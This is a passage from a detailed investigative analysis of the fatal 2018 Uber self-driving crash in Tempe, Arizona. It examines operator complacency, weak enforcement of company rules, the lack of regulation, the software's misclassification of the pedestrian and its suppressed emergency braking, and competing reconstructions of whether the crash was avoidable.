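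That last result may not apply to Uber's arrangement, even though the tagging took little effort and for most of a shift the operator had only to watch. A 30-minute session full of malfunctions is very different from a shift of several hours in which nothing dangerous happens. Someone with too little to do may also turn to an easy second task, such as using a phone.

Complacency also occurs outside the laboratory. The NTSB cites studies of air traffic controllers and aviation crashes, and its own investigation of the 1995 grounding of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket. Robert Sumwalt, then the agency's chairman, told a Senate committee that drivers monitor automation poorly and "do not perform well on tasks requiring passive vigilance" (Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*).

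Developers had a warning about driver inattention before the Tempe crash. In May 2016, a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in a collision with a truck near Williston, Florida, and the NTSB included inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause. In 2017, it recommended that six carmakers develop better ways to detect when drivers were disengaged and alert them. The recommendation covered driver-assistance systems in cars on sale, not Uber's prototypes. But Uber's operators had much the same task as the Tesla driver, and their cars did not alert them when they looked away.

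Operators in Tempe could easily become complacent because they drove the same downtown loop repeatedly. The fleet completed roughly 50,000 laps, or some 560,000 miles. The operator in the crash had driven the loop in autonomous mode 73 times since her training, or about 820 miles and 29 hours at 24 minutes a lap. Landsberg attributed her behaviour to those 73 uneventful trips.

The leaked figures complicate his explanation. At one intervention every 13 miles, the operator of an Uber car in Arizona would have taken over about every 27 minutes, or slightly less than once a lap, so the system did not seldom fail. His explanation could still hold if most interventions were for minor problems. An operator whose car hesitates at construction zones several times a shift learns to expect that, but she may learn very little about a sudden failure on an open road. The 1993 experiment also suggests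 that people can become complacent about a mediocre system if its performance is consistent.

Complacency describes inadequate monitoring, but the operator in Tempe was also breaking company policy and state law by streaming a television show at the wheel. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which may be right, since few people would stream a show in a car they expected to crash. But the research better explains why someone would come to feel safe looking away than why they would decide to break a clear rule, and supervision exists partly to enforce such rules.

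### Cameras and supervisors

Uber ATG said managers examined video from the operator-facing cameras at random to check that operators were following company policies. It could not document how often they checked, because it kept records only when a check found an infraction. It also said the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible infraction. Supervisors told the NTSB they rarely reviewed the video.

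Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Without a record of the clean checks, nobody can tell whether phone use was routine or limited to a few careless people. Either way, Uber ATG knew before the crash that some operators used phones at work.

The company dismissed nine of the 18 and gave the other nine remedial training. Its disciplinary rules classed using a phone while operating a vehicle as a critical infraction, the most serious kind, for which the penalty was dismissal. The NTSB does not explain why half kept their jobs. Some cases may have been less serious than others, but the company evidently did not always enforce the rule as written.

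Cutting the crew to one operator also weakened supervision. Uber ATG encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, and it usually reviewed video because of such a report. Once operators worked alone, no colleague was in the car to see a violation. The company could have made up for this by checking more video at random, but the NTSB found no sign that it did.

Even infrequent checks might have caught an operator who habitually used a phone. Suppose an operator uses a phone on half of all shifts, and a supervisor reviews one randomly chosen shift a month. The chance that five reviewed shifts all happen to be ones without phone use is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The camera would show the operator repeatedly glancing down even if the phone was low on the console and out of view.

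As far as the NTSB could tell, nobody had reviewed any video of the operator involved in the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had no disciplinary record. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, when she moved to the sole operator's role. The criteria were professionalism, collaboration, and initiative or ownership, which a supervisor could assess without knowing whether she watched the road.

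Uber ATG applied other policies just as loosely. It explained the phone ban in the first week of training and included it in a booklet, but operators did not sign it. The company's drug policy called for tests before employment, at random, on suspicion and after crashes. The NTSB found that the company had applied the policy sporadically and had never tested this operator, even after the crash. IEEE Spectrum reported that Uber admitted it had never carried out any drug checks. The NTSB found no sign that drugs affected the operator, so the lapse is mainly evidence of how the company treated its own rules.

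### Who was responsible for safety

Uber ATG had more than 1,000 employees in March 2018 but no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that job. Combining the roles creates a conflict because operations benefits from having more cars on the road, while a safety manager sometimes has to call for fewer.

The company also had no formal safety plan and no document setting out who was responsible for assessing risk. It had core values, such as "do the right thing". According to Transport Topics, Uber said after the NTSB published these findings that it had had safety policies and procedures, though no formal safety plan. It also said it regretted the crash and had since made critical improvements.

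Uber's reply is accurate but incomplete. Besides rules on phones and drugs, the company had policies on seat belts and driving hours. In February 2018, it sent supervisors a memo reminding them that tired operators could go home without being disciplined. But rules for operators do not address the risks created by the company's own decisions, and Uber ATG had nobody whose sole job was to assess those risks.

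Each decision seems easier to defend alone than in combination with the others. Uber ATG suppressed the software's emergency braking because of false alarms, switched off Volvo's braking because the equipment conflicted, and removed the second operator because a tablet had simplified the work. The NTSB observed that removing the second operator was more significant because the company had already removed or limited technical safeguards. With the ADS engaged, almost nothing would stop the car in a sudden emergency if the remaining operator looked away.

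The evidence that Uber ATG deliberately counted on one safeguard to cover for another is strong only for emergency braking, where the company's design explicitly relied on the operator to take control. The documented reason for disabling Volvo's systems is incompatibility. Uber may also have felt able to do without them because it had an operator, but that is an inference. The company cited the tablet as its reason for removing the second operator, and nothing published shows that it considered what the software could no longer do.

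### Arizona's rules

Arizona required little of companies testing automated vehicles. An executive order of August 2015 allowed them to test and operate the vehicles with or without anyone inside. Its only condition on the driving itself was that someone, in the car or elsewhere, should be able to direct the vehicle's movement if necessary. The order did not tell the Arizona Department of Transportation to require applications.

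Uber ATG briefly ran its cars in California until the state ejected them for lacking a valid permit, IBTimes UK reported. The Phoenix area later became the company's main testing ground. One company document gave a "favorable regulatory environment" and good weather as the reasons, according to *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, a copy of the New York Times report on Dailymotion.

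California adopted its first testing regulations in 2014. To get a permit for testing with an operator, a company has to give its operators special training, test first in controlled conditions, and report crashes and disengagements. Such a process might not have changed much in Tempe. Uber ATG also trained its operators, and the California conditions listed by the NTSB do not include a second operator or real-time monitoring of attention. The agency noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether any state's rules made testing safer. An application would at least have required Uber ATG to describe its precautions to someone outside the company. Pennsylvania, where Uber ATG was based and also tested, had no guidance of its own before the crash.

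The federal government did not fill the gap either. NHTSA's policy of September 2017 listed 12 areas of safety that developers might cover in a voluntary self-assessment, which the agency would not approve or reject. It only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the driver's attention was "reasonable and appropriate". The NTSB traced part of the problem to the usual division of work, in which NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. A test car does not fit that division neatly, because a person supervises while the software drives.

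On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, Arizona's governor issued a new order. Companies testing without anyone in the car now had to state in writing that their vehicles met federal standards or had an exemption, and that the vehicles could stop safely on their own if the system failed. The department had no process for checking these statements. Companies testing with a person inside had only to follow existing laws and regulations, and Arizona set no conditions for training that person or keeping them attentive. Uber ATG always had someone in the car, so it submitted nothing.

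## The crash of 18 March 2018, second by second

On the night of the crash, the safeguards still working in the car were the software's limited emergency response and the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, 44. She left the garage at 9:14 p.m., according to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2018), and was finishing her second lap of the downtown loop when the car came up North Mill Avenue at 9:58.

The road was dry, the street lights were on, and the speed limit was 45 mph. The nearest crosswalk was about 115 metres ahead, at Curry Road, and four signs on the median directed pedestrians to use it. The median also had X-shaped brick paving that looked like a footpath.

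The ADS had been driving without interruption for about 19 minutes. Before that, it had alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging. She took the wheel three seconds later, tagged the event on the tablet, and switched the system back on after ten seconds. This was the only takeover of the trip, according to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022).

### The recorded sequence

The NTSB built its timeline from data that Uber ATG supplied. Its investigators checked the car's movements against Volvo's recorders, and they matched. The labels and predicted paths come only from Uber's system. A camera inside the car recorded the operator's gaze, and the NTSB gives only approximate times for it.

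| Time to impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path | Software action | Operator's gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (radar) | None | Detects her and estimates her speed | Down, since about 6 s |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other (lidar) | Static, outside the car's path | Treats her as a new object | Down |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Static, outside the car's path | Drops tracking history | Down |
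| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | No avoidance | Down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane | Drops history at each change | Down |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Static, outside the car's path | Drops history | Down |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | No avoidance | Down |
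| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her | Down |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path | Steering plan fails; suppression begins | Down until about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path | Suppression ends; alert sounds; plans gradual slowdown | On the road |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | – | – | Disengages as the operator steers | On the road |
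| Impact | 39 mph | – | – | Off | – |
| 0.7 s after | 37 mph | – | – | Off; the operator brakes | – |

Some accounts of the crash give slightly different times because they rely on the *Preliminary Report*, which put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the recognition of an emergency at 1.3 seconds. The final report puts them at 5.6 and 1.2 seconds. The *Preliminary Report* also stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator, but the final timeline includes an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

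### Four seconds of wrong predictions

Radar detected Elaine Herzberg first, when she was about 3 metres out from the median kerb and the car was about 107 metres away. Lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. By then the car was roughly 100 metres from the point of impact, close to the stated range of its lidar, so the sensors did not detect her late. The system reported no sensor faults during the trip.

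Radar had estimated her speed, but the software did not carry the estimate over. When lidar detected her, the software registered her as a new object with no history and could not determine her velocity. It labelled her "other" and treated her as a stationary object in a turning lane for the next full second, while the car covered 20 metres.

At 4.2 seconds before impact, the label changed to "vehicle", which erased the history again, so the software still predicted no movement. The label then held for 0.3 seconds, long enough to build up a short history, and the prediction changed to a vehicle travelling along the left through lane, beside the car's own. Over the next second or so, the label switched back and forth several times. The software predicted a stationary object after each switch and one travelling along the left lane whenever the label held, with neither in the car's path.

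The software's third label for her, "bicycle", lasted from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. It was closer to the truth, since she was pushing one. Because the label did not change during that time, the software did not discard her history, but it still predicted that she would travel up the left lane.

She was moving fairly steadily. The NTSB places her at the edge of the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact, and the software first placed her partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds. The left lane was 4.1 metres wide, so she crossed it at about 1.7 metres per second, a brisk walk. In the second after the bicycle prediction settled, she must have moved well over a metre sideways and hardly at all along the road.

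This makes it harder to blame the crash on lost tracking history alone. For about a second the software had a stable label and a growing record of sideways movement, but its prediction did not change. It seems to have given more weight to the goal that came with the label, riding along the lane, than to the movement. This reading is tentative because the agency notes that path prediction depended on many factors not shown in its table. If it is right, keeping the full history would not have helped unless the software had also given that history more weight.

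### The last second and a half

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label went back to "other", and for the first time the predicted position was partly in the car's lane. The software treated the object as stationary and planned to pass it on the right. Herzberg was walking from left to right, so the plan would have steered the car towards where she was heading.

The plan stayed valid for two more readings. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the label changed to "bicycle" again, now with a predicted path along the car's lane, and there was no longer room to steer around her. The software then classified the situation as an emergency because of her position, though it still had not predicted that she was crossing.

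Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres away at that point. Stopping in that distance would have required steady braking of about 8.4 m/s². The software allowed only 7 m/s², so it began its one-second suppression of emergency braking. When the suppression ended, less than 4 metres remained, and the software sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard.

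The car slowed from 44.6 mph at 2.5 seconds before impact to 39 mph at impact. The NTSB attributes this to the car's planned right turn at Curry Road rather than to a reaction to Herzberg. The software planned the slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact, when it still predicted that she would stay out of the way. During the one-second suppression period, the car lost 2.7 mph, a deceleration of about 1.2 m/s², which a passenger would expect before a corner.

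In the final fifth of a second, between the alert and the operator's steering, the car lost another 1.5 mph, slowing at a faster rate than before. The gradual slowdown may have begun, but two readings so close together are weak evidence, and the agency could not tell from the data whether it had.

Vasquez turned the wheel left 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was about 35 centimetres from Herzberg. She braked 0.7 seconds after impact, by which time the car had gone roughly another 12 metres. It stopped 58 metres beyond the point of impact. Vasquez called 911. Police arrived at 10:04 p.m. and paramedics tried to revive Herzberg, but she died at the scene.

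### Where the operator was looking

About 15 minutes before the drive began, the camera inside the car recorded Vasquez taking a phone out of a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view. Records from the streaming service Hulu show that her account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers her whole time on public roads. Claims Journal (2018) identified the show as *The Voice*.

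The NTSB measured the operator's glances over the 31.5 minutes in which the car was moving on public roads. She spent 34% of that time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the console. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car travelling at 45 mph would cover more than 500 metres. It came during the first lap, on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue as the crash and about 23 minutes before it.

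In roughly the last three minutes, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before it, so its length was not unusual for her that night. It began just before radar first detected Herzberg and ended just after the software recognised the emergency, so it spanned almost everything in the timeline.

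In their own count from the video, Tempe police found that she had glanced at the same spot more than 200 times in the preceding 22 minutes, according to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018). That is about nine times a minute, close to the rate the federal investigators found for the final three minutes.

The police also put the moment she looked up later, at only half a second before impact, as Sperling reported in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming 'The Voice' on Hulu Before Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash* (2018). The difference affects how long she had to react, but on either figure she looked up before the alert sounded, so the alert didn't draw her eyes back to the road. It probably didn't prompt the steering either, because 0.18 seconds is very little time to hear a sound, understand it and turn a wheel.

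Vasquez gave investigators a different account. She said that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving, that her work phone was on the passenger seat, and that she had used neither phone until she called 911. She said she had been monitoring and interacting with the tablet just before the crash.

The tablet's data contradict part of this. She had not touched it since switching the ADS back on 19 minutes earlier, and in that time it had shown nothing that needed a response. She could still have been looking at it, because it also displayed the car's progress along the route, which an operator could check without touching the screen. But the tablet was higher up, on the dashboard, and she was looking towards the bottom of the console, where the video shows her putting the phone.

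None of these records shows what was on the phone's screen when she looked down, or whether she was watching the show or only listening to it. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, later denied in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that she had been watching it. The cause of the distraction is therefore open to some argument, but it is much harder to dispute that she was not watching the road. According to Wired, she told police that night that she saw Herzberg only "right at impact".

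The NTSB found no evidence that she was tired. She had driven to Tucson and back to see her family before starting her shift at 7:30 p.m., but she'd had the chance to sleep for seven hours the night before.

### Elaine Herzberg's crossing

Herzberg had lived in Arizona all her life and was camping in the streets near Tempe. Wired reported that she often carried a radio tuned to the local rock station and liked to colour to relax. The NTSB could not find out what she had been doing in the hours before the crash or how she had reached the median.

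She was walking east with the bicycle at her left side. She wore a dark coat, blue jeans and white shoes. The bicycle had a small, lit headlight and reflectors at the front and on the pedals, but no reflectors on its wheels. Because she was crossing at a right angle to the traffic, the headlight and reflectors faced away from the car.

In the car's forward-camera video, the pedestrian became visible only about two seconds before impact, shoes first. About a second before impact, she looked over her right shoulder towards the car. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the video.

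Tests found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that the NTSB regarded as a strong indication of impairment. They also found an inactive by-product of cannabis, but no alcohol. The agency concluded that the methamphetamine may have affected her perception and judgement. It could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed, or saw it and assumed it would slow down for her.

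The last of these would not have been a strange assumption. Other people walked along that stretch, which had no pavement. A one-day count three months later recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, although a nearby concert probably raised the numbers. Arizona law required her to give way to vehicles when crossing outside a crosswalk, and also required drivers to take due care to avoid hitting a pedestrian on any roadway.

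## What each missing safeguard could have done

After the crash, Volvo, Uber ATG, the Tempe police and Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, each examined whether a particular safeguard would have saved Elaine Herzberg. Volvo and Uber were judging their own products. None of the four could recreate the crash exactly, so every result depends on assumptions about the sensors, the driver or Herzberg's movements.

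### Volvo's braking in simulation

Volvo simulated the crash with a standard XC90 whose forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were on. Its engineers did not know exactly how Herzberg had moved, so they modelled 20 variations, taking a range of walking speeds and crossing angles from the forward-camera video. In each, she walked in a straight line at constant speed.

The simulated car detected that she was on a collision path at 50 metres, once she was within radar range and in the camera's field of view. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. According to the NTSB, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations, even if the driver did nothing. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

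In the 17 successful variations, the car avoided Herzberg without having to stop, because it slowed enough for her to walk out of its way before it arrived. This result depends on her continuing to walk. In the real crash, she turned her head towards the car about a second before impact, and Volvo's model did not account for the possibility that someone who sees a car braking hard may hurry, freeze or step back.

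Volvo chose the 20 variations to cover a range of possible movements, and nothing suggests that they were equally likely. Avoiding the crash in 17 of them therefore does not mean there was an 85% chance of avoiding it.

Volvo also assumed that its sensors worked ideally, which is optimistic when the person to be detected is wearing a dark coat and pushing a bicycle across a road at night.

Volvo's system might also have been restricted by its stated limits. Its pedestrian detection worked at up to 43 mph, and its braking could cut the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. Interpolating between the logged speeds gives about 43.6 mph for the Tempe car when the simulated brakes came on. The car dropped below 43 mph about a quarter of a second later, so a strict cut-off could have delayed the braking slightly.

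The limit on speed reduction is harder to reconcile with the simulation. Taking 28 mph off 43.6 mph leaves nearly 16 mph, yet Volvo's three simulated collisions all happened at less than 10 mph. The NTSB does not explain the difference. The stated limits may have been cautious, or the simulation may have overstated the system's performance. Even an impact at 16 mph would have been far less violent than the real one at 39 mph.

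The simulation left out any response to the warning, so it gives no direct estimate of what the warning alone could have done, but the timing suggests that it could have helped. The police thought a car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 21 metres to stop, so full braking has to begin about 1.1 seconds before impact. A warning at 2.5 seconds would have given Rafaela Vasquez 1.4 seconds to look up, understand what was happening and brake hard. That is little time for someone looking at the bottom of the console, but without a warning she looked up only about a second before impact.

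### Volvo's braking on the track

A track test can partly address the objection about ideal sensors, because the car has to detect a physical object. Thatcham Research tested the same model and year of Volvo at the same speed, with a motorised dummy crossing the road while pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. This is probably the best evidence for Volvo's system, since Thatcham did not make the car. But the NTSB's summary does not give the number of runs, how many ended in a collision, or the impact speeds.

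The evidence from Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, is less direct because it had last tested the XC90 as a 2015 model, before it introduced braking tests for pedestrians or cyclists. The pedestrian tests began in 2016 and the cyclist tests were to follow by 2018, according to *AEB Performance in the UK; A Decade of Development*, by Sari, Brookes and Avery. The NTSB therefore looked at a 2017 Volvo S90, a saloon with the same generation of driver-assistance technology. Travelling at up to 37 mph, the S90 avoided hitting an adult pedestrian crossing its path.

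The Tempe car was about 17% faster than that. Stopping distance rises with the square of speed, so it needed about 37% more room to stop with the same braking. The S90's result makes it more plausible that Volvo's system would have responded to Herzberg, but does not show that it would have avoided hitting her.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group supported by insurers, criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's system. *Fatal Uber self-driving crash would have been avoided* (2018), an article about the institute's statement, says only that the crash "could have been avoided" when it gives the institute's view in the text. David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, was more cautious in an interview that Claims Journal published, where he thought it "possible" that Herzberg would have lived if the system had been able to intervene.

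The institute's later tests support his caution. IIHS's *2026 Volvo S90* gives daytime results for cars built from 2022 onwards. In the test with a child crossing, the car avoided a collision at 12 mph, but at 25 mph it slowed only to about 13 mph before hitting the target. The car and the target differ from those in Tempe, so the result doesn't show what a 2017 XC90 would have done. It does show that a newer Volvo could still hit a pedestrian target in daylight, even when approaching at little more than half the Tempe car's speed.

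The simulation and the track tests make it likely that Volvo's system would at least have reduced the impact speed substantially. It is less certain that the system would have prevented the crash, mainly because that depends on early detection and on where Herzberg would have been when the slower car arrived.

### What an attentive driver could have seen

Four days after the crash, Tempe police returned to North Mill Avenue at 10 p.m. to measure how far away a driver could see a pedestrian. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, stood on the road with a bicycle at her left side. Another officer drove the crash car towards her at 5 mph and reported seeing her when the car was 194 metres (637 feet) from the impact site.

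This test made the pedestrian much easier to spot than she would have been in normal driving, because the officer at the wheel knew a person was standing there and drove toward her at little more than walking pace. The test was good evidence that the street lighting was adequate, but it did not reliably show when an unprepared driver would have noticed her.

NTSB investigators also checked whether anything would have blocked the driver's view. They found a clear line of sight from 5.6 seconds before impact, when the ADS first detected Herzberg about 107 metres away, until the collision. But at the moment of detection, the car was at the end of a curve and still under an overpass. The NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed her then, because drivers in a curve seldom look far outside their own lane.

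The agency therefore gave more weight to the moment when the car entered the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact and about 74 metres away. Herzberg had just reached the left through lane and was in the area that drivers normally scan on a straight road. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection by the ADS. It rounded these figures to say that a driver had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start responding.

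Those figures seem to understate the time available. The agency apparently subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time left before impact. But a braking car covers only about half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed. At the latest braking point the NTSB gave, about 2 seconds before impact, the car was still some 38 metres away and needed about 21 metres to stop. A driver could have waited well over half a second longer, although some of that time would have been needed to press the pedal and build up braking force.

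### How the police reached "avoidable"

The police used a different method and arrived at a shorter time. They began with the 194 metres from their test and reduced it in three steps, which Green, in *Death By Uber Part 2*, a critique of the police reconstruction, sets out:

- They multiplied the distance by 0.67 to represent drivers in general, which left 130 metres.
- They halved it because a real driver would not expect a pedestrian there, which left 65 metres.
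- They took off another third to find the distance at which 85% of drivers should see her clearly, which left 43.6 metres (143 feet).

At 44 mph, a car covers 43.6 metres in 2.2 seconds. Braking to a stop takes about 21 metres, so a driver would have had around 1.1 seconds to react before braking fully. The police expected a reaction time of 0.6 to 1.25 seconds. A driver at the slow end of that range would still have been travelling at about 15 mph at impact.

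However, the police concluded that braking would have prevented the crash even without stopping the car. Phoenix New Times reported their calculation that it would have given Herzberg another 0.57 seconds, enough to walk 80 centimetres when she needed only 64 to get past the car. Claims Journal quotes their conclusion that the crash was "entirely avoidable", although the calculated margin was only 16 centimetres.

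The margin was probably wider than the police thought. Their figures imply that Herzberg was walking at 1.4 metres per second. But in *Death By Uber 1*, Green calculated from the positions in the NTSB's report that she averaged 1.9 metres per second, at the high end of normal walking speed. At that pace she would have covered 1.1 metres in the extra time and cleared the car by almost half a metre.

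Green nevertheless rejects the police conclusion. He calculates that Herzberg would still have been on the median when the car was 194 metres from the impact site, nearly 10 seconds before the collision, but the officer who stood in for her was already on the road. He also objects that the police copied their corrections from a textbook without knowing where the numbers came from. He traces the halving to a 1938 experiment in which the pedestrian was a dummy straight ahead in the driver's lane, whereas Herzberg approached from the side.

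The officer's misplacement affects the result less than this suggests. By 2.2 seconds before impact, the moment the police relied on, Herzberg was in the left through lane. The police had tested positions on either side of hers, and the driver saw the officer from far away in both. It is much less certain what the corrections should have been.

Green's alternative estimate, a warning time of about 1.25 seconds, also has a problem. He gets it by applying the same corrections to the 107 metres in the NTSB's line-of-sight analysis, which was Herzberg's distance when the ADS detected her. The investigators checked for physical obstructions at that distance, but they did not find that a driver would be unable to see her from farther away. There is therefore little reason to reduce the distance as if it were the limit of visibility.

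Green's argument about human vision is stronger. A person walking steadily across a car's path stays at nearly the same angle to the driver's line of sight until the last half to three-quarters of a second, when the person suddenly looks much larger and brighter. He concludes that many normal drivers, and possibly most, would have failed to avoid the pedestrian in Tempe.

This makes "entirely avoidable" too strong. But Uber's operators were somewhat better prepared than the drivers in his argument, because they had trained for jaywalkers and regularly met them. Late braking would also have helped. Even with Green's 1.25 seconds, a driver who began full braking 0.6 seconds after noticing Herzberg would have hit her at about 29 mph instead of 39 mph.

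The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. That conclusion fits this evidence better than the police's, but it applies to someone who was already watching the road. Neither analysis estimates how often a person supervising an automated car for hours would have been watching.

No one tested what a second operator could have done. If that person had noticed Herzberg as the car entered the straight, they would have had to call out, and the driver would have had to look up and brake, all within about two and a half seconds.

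### Uber's software six months later

Uber ATG tested software from September 2018 on the sensor data from the crash. This version kept tracking history, no longer suppressed emergency braking, and treated crossing midblock as a possible goal for a pedestrian.

The company told the NTSB that the new software correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, when the car was over 75 metres away and could have stopped by slowing at about 2.6 m/s². That rate is far below the software's emergency threshold, so with a correct prediction the car's emergency rules would not have applied.

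Uber reported this result itself, and its engineers wrote the new software knowing what had gone wrong in the crash. Passing a test based on a crash you have studied for months is easier than handling one you have never seen. The new version also contained other changes, so the test does not show which change made the difference.

A single replay cannot measure false alarms either, because software that brakes for almost anything near the road would also have passed. The replay still shows that the sensors in the 2018 car had collected enough information to recognise Herzberg in time.

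### Braking in the last 1.2 seconds

The old software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The idealised calculation below estimates what would have happened if it had braked then instead of waiting. The calculation uses the logged speeds and the published limits, and does not come from the NTSB or Uber. It assumes that the brakes respond at once and ignores the gentle slowing already under way.

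The car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second). Based on the logged speeds, it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact.

Suppose first that Uber had removed suppression and changed nothing else, including the rule against braking only to reduce an impact. The car would still not have braked hard, because it could not have avoided the collision within its limits. So suppose that Uber had removed that rule too, but kept the limits of 7 m/s² on braking and 5 m/s³ on jerk. Braking would have built up gradually, and after *t* seconds:

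speed = 19.3 − 2.5*t*²

distance covered = 19.3*t* − 0.83*t*³

The car covers 22.3 metres in about 1.24 seconds. By then its speed is 19.3 − 2.5 × 1.24², or 15.5 metres per second (about 35 mph). It hits her before the braking reaches 7 m/s², because the build-up takes 1.4 seconds at that jerk limit.

After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit, braking reaches 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds. The car covers 6.6 metres in that time and slows to 18.1 metres per second, with 15.7 metres left. Its speed at impact is then:

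√(18.1² − 2 × 7 × 15.7) = 10.4 metres per second

That is about 23 mph. If the car had immediately braked at 0.92 g, or 9.0 m/s², its stopping distance would have been:

19.3² ÷ (2 × 9.0) = 20.7 metres

It would have stopped about 1.6 metres short of her.

Real brakes take time to respond, which makes each result worse. The table adds an illustrative delay of 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels almost 4 metres without slowing.

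| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Impact speed, no delay | Impact speed, 0.2 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 5 m/s³ | 35 mph | 38 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 20 m/s³ | 23 mph | 28 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | Stops 1.6 m short | 14 mph |

A delay of less than a tenth of a second would have used up the 1.6 metres in the best case.

Herzberg's own movement could also have changed the outcome. With the higher jerk limit and no delay, the car would have reached her about a quarter of a second later. At a brisk 1.7 metres per second, she would have walked about 40 centimetres farther in that time, well short of the 64 centimetres that the police thought she needed. She would have had to jog, at about 2.6 metres per second, to cover that distance. Under the old jerk limit, the car would have arrived only about 0.04 seconds later, and she would have moved a few centimetres.

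An early outside estimate of the last moments was more optimistic. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* quotes a researcher, Humphreys, who thought the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in 1.3 seconds, which requires average braking of about 6.5 m/s². The car could have braked that hard, but the jerk limit in Uber's software would have held the average over the same period to half as much.

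Removing suppression alone would therefore have changed little. Even if Uber had also removed the rule against braking for an unavoidable collision, the car would still have hit at 35 mph instead of 39 under the old jerk limit.

Recognising the danger sooner would have helped much more. About 2.2 seconds before impact, one second before the software recognised the emergency, the car was some 42 metres away and could still just have stopped within all of the old limits. If the software had predicted Herzberg's crossing by then, it would have had no reason to suppress its braking.

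## Who and what was held responsible, 2018 to 2023

### From the pedestrian to the operator

Tempe police gave the first official explanation of the crash the day after it happened. Sylvia Moir, then the city's police chief, told the San Francisco Chronicle that, judging by footage from the car's cameras, "it would have been difficult to avoid this collision". *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car* (Jenkins, 2018) reports that she thought Uber was probably not at fault and that Elaine Herzberg might be to blame. She also relayed the operator's account that Herzberg had walked out in front of the car "like a flash".

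The police released the video on 21 March. Fortune (2018) said it raised new questions about Moir's description of someone darting into traffic. Later evidence supports that doubt, because Herzberg had been walking across the road for more than five seconds. But the video also made Moir's main point look reasonable, because Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before impact. The street was better lit than it looks in the video. Polk (2019), a county prosecutor who reviewed the case a year later, concluded that the video "likely does not accurately depict the events that occurred".

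Moir had spoken when her department had barely begun its investigation. The Phoenix New Times reported critics' complaints that she had embarrassed the department and eroded public trust. One critic was not neutral, as he was a lawyer helping a former chief sue the city, but her department did later contradict her.

The NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018 turned attention to Uber. It disclosed that Volvo's factory emergency braking was off whenever the automated driving system was driving, and that Uber's own software did not make emergency stops. Some press accounts merged these two facts. Fortune (2019), for example, wrote that the car's "automated braking system had been disabled" to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour, but that was Uber's reason for restricting its own software, not for switching off Volvo's braking.

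iNFOnews' *Official* (2019) kept the two systems apart but overstated the restriction, reporting that Uber's own system could not brake automatically. It could, within limits, if it recognised a problem early enough. The distinction matters for blame. "Disabled brakes" suggests that someone switched off a working safety feature to get a smoother ride. The documented version sounds less reckless, but it involves two gaps in the car's protection instead of one.

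In June 2018, Tempe police published their full findings and called the crash "entirely avoidable". According to ABC15, they said it "would not have occurred" if Rafaela Vasquez had been monitoring the vehicle and the road. In three months, the department had gone from suggesting that the pedestrian was to blame to concluding that the operator was, without blaming Uber either time.

### Uber settles and avoids prosecution

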